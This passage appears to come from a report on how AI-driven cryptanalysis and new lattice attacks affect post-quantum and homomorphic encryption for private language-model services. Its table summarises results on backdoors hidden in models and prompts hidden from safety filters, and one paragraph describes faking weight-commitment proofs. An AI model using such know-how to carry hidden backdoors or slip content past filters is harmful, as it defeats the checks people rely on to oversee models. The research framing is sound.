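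A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the attack the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the weakest settings of the new US encryption standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) therefore advises organizations already using those standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical.

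Unstructured lattices fared better. Anthropic found no faster attack on the mainstream systems that use them, and CIRG says other results in the same release strengthen their theoretical foundation. However, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for some settings that takes 2<sup>Θ(n / ln ln n)</sup> steps. The saving over exponential time grows extremely slowly, since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million.

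| Result | What it assumes | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor hidden from someone who can only query the model | Secure digital signatures exist | Stands |
| Backdoor hidden from someone who has the weights (random Fourier features) | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | Stands |
| Backdoor hidden from someone who has the weights (one hidden layer) | Hidden groups in random networks are hard to find | Stands |
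| Prompts hidden from a filter faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Stands, though a large quantum computer would break the best-known puzzle |
| Prompts hidden from any efficient filter, with a cooperating model | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist | Stands |
| Most practical homomorphic encryption | Problems on structured lattices are hard | Weaker in theory, with no practical attack |

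A separate discovery may matter more for the methods described earlier. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the findings target elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures. The theorem on signature-based backdoors still holds, because it requires only that some secure signature scheme exists. But Pedersen commitments usually rely on elliptic curves, as do the signatures in most enclave attestations. A developer who could break the curve could pass off one set of weights as another and still produce a valid proof. US authorities do not consider the findings an immediate and widespread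 threat.

AI also finds mistakes in how designers use hard problems. In August, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) reported in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* that their AI agents had broken eight published constructions, including a voting protocol that no longer let coerced voters hide their votes. The underlying hardness assumption remained intact in every case. An encrypted AI service could fail in the same way.

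### What this means for homomorphic encryption

Smart noted in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024) that homomorphic encryption rests on LWE. CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, uses a structured version of LWE built on the same kind of ring that Anthropic's attack exploits. CIRG's assessment does not discuss homomorphic encryption, but its reasoning suggests that CKKS is more exposed than the US standards. Those standards keep the ring's degree at 256 and gain security by adding components, whereas CKKS uses one component with a very large degree. For example, the block size in the system that packs 32,768 numbers into each block implies a degree of 65,536.

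Designers usually strengthen such a scheme by raising the degree. If an attack takes 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 doubles the exponent. If it takes n<sup>c log n</sup> steps, which is 2<sup>c(log n)²</sup> with logs in base 2, the exponent rises only from 225c to 256c, or by 14%. Larger degrees therefore add much less protection against a future quantum computer than designers expected. The number of steps also depends on other settings, such as the size of the errors, and nobody has a quantum computer remotely large enough to run the attack.

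*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling and that attacks of this kind make it stronger. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of CIRG's 21 members, is affiliated with the same company. Their technical judgement agrees with that of cryptographers who have no such stake. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) was already more sceptical in June, before the November attack, arguing that no expert would still rely on ideal lattices, the structured lattices behind the original security proof for Ring-LWE.

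A hospital that sends encrypted patient records to a server today has to consider whether someone might store them and decrypt them decades later. CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that breaking one is not enough to read the data. This is simple for a message, which the sender can encrypt twice, but much harder for homomorphic encryption, because the server has to calculate on the encrypted data and nearly every practical scheme for that relies on lattices. Designers could switch to unstructured lattices, but those are less efficient, and encrypted language models already take minutes to produce a word.
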